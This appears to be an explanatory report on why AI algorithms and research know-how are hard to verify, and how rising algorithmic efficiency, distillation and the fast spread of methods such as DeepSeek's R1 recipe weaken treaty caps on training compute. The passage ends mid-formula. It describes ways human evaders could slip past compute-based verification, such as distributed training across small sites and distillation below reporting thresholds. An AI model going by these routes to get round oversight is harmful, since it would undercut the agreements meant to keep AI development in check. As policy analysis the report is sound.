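# Why AI algorithms and research know-how are hard to verify, and what that means for agreements that limit compute

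## What drives AI progress and why agreements regulate compute

Most proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit computing power. Governments would count the specialised chips that AI systems run on, inspect the buildings that house them and forbid the largest training projects. But AI systems also improve because researchers find better methods, which can be stored in a file or in someone's memory and are easy to copy. An agreement that controls only chips does not control this part of AI progress.

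### Three inputs and one model

AI has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute for short. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call these the "AI triad" in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and add the skilled people who bring them together. Data is the material a system learns from, which for a language model is mostly text. Algorithms determine what happens to the data, and include the model's architecture and the procedure that adjusts the model. Compute is the hardware capacity needed to run the algorithms.

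A training run combines all three. A current AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The size of a run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

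Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published almost everything about it. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, and its main pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) on up to 1,024 H100s, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Including the later stages, the work took about 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

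Those figures allow two estimates of the FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10^24. The second estimate uses the hardware's speed. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The Olmo team reached 41% of that peak and processed 1,960 tokens a second on each chip, so each token took about 2.1 × 10^11 operations and the whole run took about 1.1 × 10^24. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates could still calculate an upper limit of about 3.5 × 10^24 operations for main pretraining by assuming the chips ran at full theoretical speed.

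FLOP measure the total work in a run. Analysts use H100-equivalents to measure hardware capacity, meaning how much work the hardware can do per second. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

The training recipe is the full set of choices that turns this compute into a particular model. For Olmo 3, it includes the mix of web pages, academic papers and code in the training data, the speed at which the parameters change, and a design in which three of every four layers use only the last 4,096 tokens. It also includes the order of the training stages. Broad pretraining comes first, followed by a smaller batch of high-quality text with many mathematics and coding problems, then long documents, and then several rounds of post-training that teach the model to reason step by step. Apart from the data itself, the whole recipe fits into a long paper and some public code. Ettinger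 and colleagues developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the large one.

### Checking on a rival

A state that slows its own AI work while a rival continues in secret falls behind. It may not even become safer, since an uncontrolled system or a leaked weapon design would do the same damage wherever it came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why rival powers might refuse any limit they cannot check. Verification means that one party gains evidence, independent of the other's word, that the other is keeping to the rules. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists three uses for it: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting an honest party prove its honesty.

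Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks. Suppose a state declares a data centre and reports that the chips there only answer users' questions. Inspectors first have to confirm that the report is true and that the reported activity is legal. They then have to rule out unreported activity, whether in spare hours at the same data centre or in a second, hidden building. The evidence could come from security features in the chips, from devices that record network traffic or power use, and from whistleblowers, interviewed staff and spies.

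All this has to happen without revealing either side's models, code or military secrets to the other, and much of the equipment does not yet exist in a form secure against a determined government. Experts disagree sharply about how soon it could. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for building monitoring features into chips that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

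### Why chips suit inspection

What worries governments is what an AI system can do, and a limit on compute addresses that only indirectly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would ideally have an international body approve each dangerous project on the strength of a reasoned safety argument. They fall back on compute thresholds because the science of AI safety is too immature for that. The most capable models tend to be the ones with the largest training runs, which makes training compute, in the words of MIRI's *Summary* of that work, a "useful, though imperfect, proxy". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI.)

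Compute is also more practical to regulate than the other inputs to AI. Sastry and colleagues rate each input on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and how few firms control the supply. Compute gets the top mark on all four. Algorithms rate low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two. Data is just as hard to detect and comes from far more suppliers, though its owners can exclude others somewhat more easily. Skilled people rate medium on everything except quantifiability, because nobody has a good way to measure talent.

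These ratings are expert judgements from early 2024 and are not based on measurements, but later evidence mostly supports the ratings for compute.

Detectability has the best public evidence. Large AI data centres need so much electricity and cooling that they are visible from orbit, and Epoch AI, a research group, recognises them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. By September 2026 its database, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, used satellite images and permits to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The method also works in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite imagery, that a site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The database still lacks more than half of the world's AI compute, but governments can find more than a research group can because they can compel owners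 to report and can send inspectors.

A thing is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and while one user occupies the chip, nobody else can use it. Everyone can use a published algorithm at the same time, and taking the original offline does not remove the copies.

Chips are also easy to count on site, but estimates made from outside have wide margins of error. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes about 1.7 million of them to OpenAI and between 1.0 and 2.5 million to Google DeepMind.

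A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Five American companies held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An agreement could therefore start with a few factories and a few large owners. It would have to start soon, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and China is building its own supply chain.

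### The 2025 draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft treaty that gives the arms control precedent for each article. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. The draft is still useful because its limits are numerical and it explicitly restricts research as well as hardware.

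A compute cap can take two forms. A FLOP cap limits the total operations in a training run, and a hardware cap limits the chips an actor may hold. The draft combines them. Its FLOP thresholds are below, with the time that 16 H100s would need to reach each one if they ran at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

| Threshold | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
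| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of models that already exist | About 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training runs | 2 years |

Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. For runs between the monitoring threshold and the bans, a developer must hand over its training code, data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques from an official whitelist.

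Many existing models were trained with more compute than the ban would allow. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model is just over the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the permitted amount, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by the middle of 2025. They set it so low partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. Many of those models are freely available for download and no treaty can recall them, so the separate limit of 10^23 is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

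The hardware cap makes the FLOP cap enforceable. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspection. Each state has 120 days to find and register its clusters. Smaller clusters may stay where they are, on the reasoning that nobody will wait two years for a forbidden run to finish on so few chips.

For the largest fleets, a register achieves little by itself. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 110,000 times the size of the largest cluster the draft lets go unregistered. If the whole fleet could work on one training run at the Olmo team's efficiency, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI converts chips by their 8-bit speed and the draft by their 16-bit speed. The draft therefore also requires continuous checks on what registered chips are doing, using inspectors, cameras,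 power measurements and repeat runs of declared work.

The weak point of compute limits is finding small clusters. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to locate and 10,000 probably easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Baker and colleagues study verification only for uses of thousands of chips over several months. Clusters near a limit of 16 chips would be far too small for satellites or power bills to reveal, so enforcing that limit would depend on sales records, police work and informants.

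The drafters have already had to revise the draft's definition of a cluster, which originally counted only processing speed. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) described how an evader could get around that definition by spreading thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and training one model across them over the internet. The draft already banned this, but an inspector who found one of the sites would have seen nothing illegal. Under the new definition, a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Using a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments, MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the evader's costs and requires five times as many sites. The loophole came more from training methods than from hardware. The drafters had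 set their limits on the assumption that ordinary internet connections were too slow for serious training, and methods that need less communication undermine that assumption.

The second pillar of the draft restricts research into new training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A technical body would sort such work into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which states must not fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. The draft relies mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work for enforcement.

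### One factor of a product

Scher and colleagues describe research bans as controversial and normally a bad idea. They include one because of a simple relation:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If today's methods have an efficiency of 1, a method that reaches the same capability with half the operations has an efficiency of 2. With that method, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what previously took 2 × 10^24. A compute cap does not stop efficiency from rising, and by the estimate the draft relies on, efficiency has been growing about threefold a year. The coalition could lower its thresholds to compensate, and the draft gives it a fast procedure for doing so. But to choose the new thresholds, it would need to know how far efficiency had risen, including in laboratories with strong reasons to conceal their progress.

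The physical signs of compute don't show whether algorithms have improved. A data centre that switches to a better training method keeps the same chips and register entry, and uses about as much power as before. Inspectors would read the code of declared runs above 10^22 FLOP and might notice an unfamiliar technique, but much research uses less compute than that. The small test models for which Ettinger and colleagues designed their benchmarks had up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, so each took up to roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP to train. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s could train one in under eleven hours, and nobody would have to register the chips or report the run.

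## Why algorithms leave no physical trace and spread cheaply

### Rival and nonrival goods

Two properties from economics, rivalry and excludability, distinguish a chip from the method that runs on it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, sorted goods by these properties to explain long-run growth. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which depends on the law as well as the technology. A loaf of bread is both rival and excludable. The design for a disk drive is nonrival, because any number of factories can work from the same drawings at once, and it is only partly excludable.

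Romer's argument rests on what happens when a firm expands. If X stands for the rival inputs (factories and workers) and A for the design, then multiplying the rival inputs by λ multiplies the output by λ:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

A firm that has spent 10,000 hours engineering a hard drive can double production by building a second factory, without repeating the engineering. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. AI methods can be reused in the same way. A method that halves the compute a model needs only has to be discovered once, and it then works on one chip or on a million.

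| | H100 chip | Weights of a 32-billion-parameter model | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two users have all of it at once? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What exists physically | A circuit board in a server | A file of about 64 gigabytes | Some code, a document or a memory |
| Cost of a second one | About $30,000 | The time to copy the file | The time to read or explain it |
| How an owner keeps others out | Possession | Encryption and guarded servers | Secrecy, contracts and sometimes patents |

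A trained model's parameters, called weights, are harder to move than a method because a company can lock them on its own servers and sell only the model's answers. People have to understand a method to use it, and they can take that knowledge with them when they leave the company.

### What an inspector could see

Inspectors can find plenty of physical evidence at a uranium enrichment plant. Thousands of centrifuges stand in long halls, and the pipework between them affects how highly the plant can enrich. Uranium arrives and leaves in steel cylinders that inspectors weigh and sample. Swabs from walls and equipment pick up particles that can reveal enrichment beyond the declared level. A kilogram of enriched uranium in one warhead cannot also be in another, so a gap in the accounts may mean that someone has diverted material.

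A training method has no such inventory. Consider the one behind R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how an ordinary language model learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts the same question 16 times. A simple program then checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution, and awards points for a correct answer and for the required layout. Each attempt gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

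advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If all 16 attempts have the right layout and four have the right answer, each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. This algorithm is called GRPO, and the rest of it limits how far the model can shift in one update and how far it can drift from a reference version.

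The score can be computed in one line of code. DeepSeek added a four-sentence instruction to reason before answering, a set of questions with checkable answers, and some numerical settings. After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, a trial version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The software that runs this efficiently on many chips is much longer, but it is also only a set of files.

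Data leaves more of a trace than algorithms do. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Developers buy much of this data. Surge AI, one of the suppliers, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Investigators can look for invoices and contractors, although the finished dataset is as easy to copy as any other file.

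### How methods travel

Algorithms spread most easily through publication, which helps leading companies as well as those behind them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the large companies still follow the academic literature and can copy whatever their poorer rivals release. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also reveal their architecture, because the software needs it to run them. They reveal much less about how the developer trained them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

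Staff who move between companies can take unpublished knowledge with them. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* describes companies recruiting competitors' staff who might know the "secret sauce" behind a particular ability, and judges that knowledge spreads slowly and at high cost this way. Pay also affects where staff go. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the richest companies are well placed to attract rivals' staff and keep their own.

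In distillation, as the term is now often loosely used, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. This transfers abilities without revealing how the strong model's developer produced them. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. How much this helped them is disputed. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the Open Weights Escalation* argues that distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, Moonshot's strong model of July 2026.

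Stealing an algorithm leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Prosecutions of engineers for taking AI secrets cover only the thefts that someone detected.

A rival may also work out a method independently, which is easier once it knows the method exists. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first runner did. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It disclosed using reinforcement learning but kept the details and the model's full reasoning secret. Within months, several other developers had reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

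Outsiders often cannot tell how a developer obtained a method. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) cites reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. An inspector checking whether a state had broken a research ban would face the same difficulty, because a legally downloaded model, a stolen file and an independent discovery can all lead to the same code.

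### How far behind the followers are

Nobody measures the spread of methods directly. The nearest substitute is the time that open or foreign models take to match the leaders' results.

By this measure, open-weight models are only a few months behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index and counted the days since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

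Other comparisons give longer lags. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In cybersecurity, Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matches closed models from half a year earlier. Partly because developers can tune their models to well-known tests, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was six months behind, while Raschka's index put it at 95 days.

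The choice of measure affects how large the gap between developers appears, even when nobody is gaming it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any score with a ceiling, developers with a fixed budget eventually catch up with those whose spending grows exponentially, because the leaders run out of room to improve. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can handle, the gap can last forever. Measuring the gap in days avoids part of this problem, because stretching a test's scale does not change the date on which a model reached a given score. This method stops working once the leading models all score near the maximum.

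These lags reflect differences in chips, data and skill as well as the spread of methods. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The lags are also counted from public releases, and a laboratory may have used a method privately for months before that. They are still informative because the companies' resources differ so much. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. Companies with that little compute could hardly stay within months of the leaders unless they were obtaining good methods or the outputs of good models, or were inventing equally good methods themselves, and either explanation is a problem for a compute agreement.

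### The spread of the R1 recipe

On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper. DeepSeek says the training that turned its existing base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

On 21 January, a day after R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, opened a code repository for the first public imitation, *TinyZero* (2025). It applied the R1-Zero method to a small model and simple arithmetic puzzles for under $30. The repository takes up 2.3 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. *TinyZero* showed that the method worked on these puzzles, which is far from matching R1.

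Larger efforts followed within weeks, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys them. DeepSeek had published its algorithm and reward rules but withheld the training data and many of the settings, so some groups reran the reinforcement learning with their own data and variants of GRPO. Others took the shorter route of distillation. They gathered problems, had R1 solve them, discarded wrong solutions and trained existing models on the rest. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter distilled model had scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A project called AM reached 72.7% at the same size with 1.4 million examples, and Light-R1 reached 73.0% with about 79,000. LIMO reached 57.1% with only 817 carefully chosen examples, some of them written by human experts.

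This kind of copying takes little compute. The set DeepSeek used to train its student models had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through that set takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That would cost roughly $1,100 at the Olmo team's efficiency and chip price. Under MIRI's draft treaty, R1's own training would have been illegal because it used four times the compute limit. One pass of distillation would fall far below the treaty's reporting threshold, and 16 H100s, the largest cluster exempt from registration, could finish it in about 35 hours at the Olmo team's efficiency. These estimates don't include generating the examples with R1, and they assume that R1 and a good model to train already exist.

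*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, gave a fuller account of the method, including the settings. By then the method was already widely used. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Scientific American* that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

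### Where written instructions fall short

Sociologists of science have good evidence that, for other technologies, putting a method on paper is not enough to let anyone use it. Much of what an expert knows is tacit, meaning that the expert uses it without being able to write it all down.

The classic case is a new type of gas laser developed in Canada. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to build one. The design was in the journals, but Collins found no team that had succeeded from published sources alone. Every team with a working laser had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and some teams failed even with that help. Certain electrical leads had to be short, for example, and for some time even people with working lasers did not know that this mattered.

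Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the same argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said their work depended on judgement that recruits acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues. Even with a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb from its spies in 1945, the Soviet Union did not test a copy until 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American project, did not test a bomb until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and training successors, the ability to build the weapons could fade, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

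That would be encouraging for an agreement to halt AI research, but the nuclear evidence is mixed. Much of the Soviet and British delay came from producing plutonium, a physical bottleneck. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design, but not build, a bomb from public information. In under three years they had a design that experts considered credible.

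Undocumented know-how is even less of a barrier to copying finished AI methods, because code runs as written. Someone building a laser from a diagram can fail because of any detail the diagram omits, but someone who copies a training program, its settings and its data gets the undocumented details too, even if no one understands them. DeepSeek's R1 also depended on such a detail, the clip ratio, which limits how strongly one update can reinforce an attempt. DeepSeek found that a low value made the model worse, while a high one could make training unstable. Groups copying R1 in early 2025 had to find a workable value by experiment, but the value has been publicly available since September 2025.

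Tacit knowledge matters more for developing new methods than for copying existing ones. Researchers have to choose which ideas to test on scarce chips, guess which small results will hold in a large model and work out why a run has gone wrong. Copying does not seem to replace this work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which had plenty of published methods to draw on, still spent much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. But the skill is not confined to a few laboratories. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

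AI agents could change this by making research skill easy to copy. Romer treated human skill as rival, since a person can be in only one place at a time and training a second person costs as much as training the first. That is true of a researcher's judgement as long as it exists only in people. If a model acquires the same judgement, it becomes part of the weights, and anyone who owns, steals or downloads the file can start a thousand copies without training anyone. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the leading companies' gains from using their own models in research noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Each copy would still need chips to run, so a limit on compute would also limit how many copies could work at once.

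## How better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit

New methods reach rivals within months, so software keeps improving everywhere while a compute cap stays fixed. The faster the compute needed for a given capability falls, the sooner the cap stops limiting that capability.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

In symbols, the formula for effective compute is

E = A × C

Here C is the number of FLOP in a training run, and A is efficiency relative to a starting date at which A equals 1. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, it equals g^t after t years. A capability that takes C0 operations today will then need only

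C(t) = C0 / g^t

The cap stops blocking that capability once C(t) has fallen to the level of the cap, which happens after

t = log(C0 / cap) / log(g)

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and a treaty bans training runs above 10^24, as one drafted by Scher and colleagues does. Developers would then need a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency to reach the capability within the limit. Fogelson and colleagues roughly calculate that halving a model's error rate on a benchmark takes a slightly smaller gain. Developers would achieve the hundredfold gain in about 4.2 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, in 2 years if it grows tenfold a year, and in about 15 years if it grows 20-fold a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year. Researchers have published evidence for all three rates.

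A cap still slows AI progress considerably, even as better algorithms weaken it. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for governments. With efficiency also improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Under a cap, it would grow only threefold. Over four years, effective compute would grow about 50,000-fold without a cap and 81-fold with one.

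The formula treats g as a constant, but a cap might lower it by making experiments harder, and AI systems that do research might raise it.

### Where the threefold estimate comes from

The threefold figure, on which Scher and colleagues also rely, goes back to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Its data were the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles and news text. The prediction error is called the loss, and a lower loss is better. Earlier research had shown that loss falls in a regular way as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D):

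loss = floor + a/N^α + b/D^β

The floor is the error that no model can avoid, and a, b, α and β are constants estimated from the data. To add time to this equation, Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each token contributes more in later models, by a factor that grows exponentially with publication date. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that was good at predicting the loss of models they had left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, the cap in the example above would last between 2.5 and 8 years.

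These estimates cover pretraining only. They also assume that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which is false. Developers with the most compute often have the best methods too, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse in a statistical model. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, conceded that this objection to his own paper was potentially devastating.

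### Gains that grow with scale

A statistical trend doesn't show which inventions produced the improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by experiment. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tested how much of it they could reproduce.

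They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers undo one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. They tested changes such as better optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters) and better ways of encoding word order. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a small model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as a design from before 2017. Even after they added estimates from the literature for data and other changes, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

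Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, all under 30 million parameters. The LSTM, the usual design for language before 2017, reads text one token after another. The Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models, relates all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. The Transformer's advantage was the same 7.9-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one, which takes a larger run. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical large run in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching from an LSTM to even an early Transformer.

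A method like this is called a scale-dependent innovation because its benefit grows with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues identified one other. Until 2022, the prevailing advice was to spend most additional compute on larger models, which left too little for more data. Correcting this balance raised compute efficiency 3.7-fold at the 2023 scale. The change is named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Together, all the other improvements they counted raised efficiency only 2.6-fold, and they helped about equally at every size.

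The product of these gains is roughly 3,400, close to the paper's total of 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculated each one's share on a logarithmic scale. The move to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 could finish in under a minute, the researchers think the gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold.

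The extrapolation is the weak point because the LSTM runs all stayed below 10^17 FLOP. The figures for 2023 extend a trend by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in its slope changes them greatly. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses. The conclusion that two changes produced most of the gain is more reliable, since it held when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% in either direction. But their experiments did not test better data or extend to the reasoning models of 2024.

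### Better data and the tenfold estimate

In its February 2026 revision, Epoch AI's best guess is much higher, at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This estimate covers all software progress in training, including better data and post-training.

The interval is wide because there are few models to compare. One common method is to choose a level of capability and track how the least compute used by any model at that level falls over time. A single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute fell that fast every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method to check a statistical model and got a central estimate of tenfold a year, but individual results ranged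 from twofold to 400-fold.

A tenfold efficiency gain each year would also mean that DeepSeek-V3 used compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released almost six years earlier. The two designs are too similar for new algorithms to explain a gap that large. Epoch AI thinks scale-dependence explains part of it and better data much of the rest. It draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025), which argued that developers had moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on text they select, clean and often generate for the tasks they want a model to do well.

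Small-scale experiments give some support for this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published model designs and public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Over that period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. Using the newest data and design together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, well below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han attribute this partly to the small size of their runs and to their test, a set of fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

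Distillation can save far more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Standard estimates of software progress leave out the teacher's training compute, so distilled models make progress look faster than it is. Distillation doesn't let a developer go beyond the best teacher available. Under a new treaty, though, the teacher could be any downloadable model trained above the cap before the treaty took effect.

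*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an article from February 2026, examines one case: nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. The article tentatively divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for software that makes fuller use of the chips. Only the better data and learning algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, by an estimated 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger estimate, crediting algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss.

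Software that makes fuller use of the chips weakens a hardware cap, because the permitted chips finish more work each day. This gain is limited by the chips' theoretical speed. The Olmo 3 team already reached 41% of that speed, so even perfect software could make its run only about 2.4 times faster. Such software doesn't weaken a FLOP cap, because the run still takes the same number of operations.

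### Training efficiency and the price of use

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

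The price of using a finished model can fall even as training takes more compute. Small models cost less to run, so developers train them on far more data than would minimize the training compute needed to reach the same loss. Patel and Han say that leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained". A cap on training compute would make overtraining harder.

Prices also depend on hardware and competition. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove these influences by looking only at open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware. It found that models still became about three times as efficient to run each year.

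Using 13 as the value of g for a training cap would therefore be a mistake. Falling prices still matter to an agreement because they let more people afford to use existing capabilities, and a limit on training does not affect that.

### Why scale-dependence favours a cap

The simple formula uses the same efficiency for runs of every size. If the best methods are scale-dependent, efficiency itself depends on compute:

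E = A(C) × C

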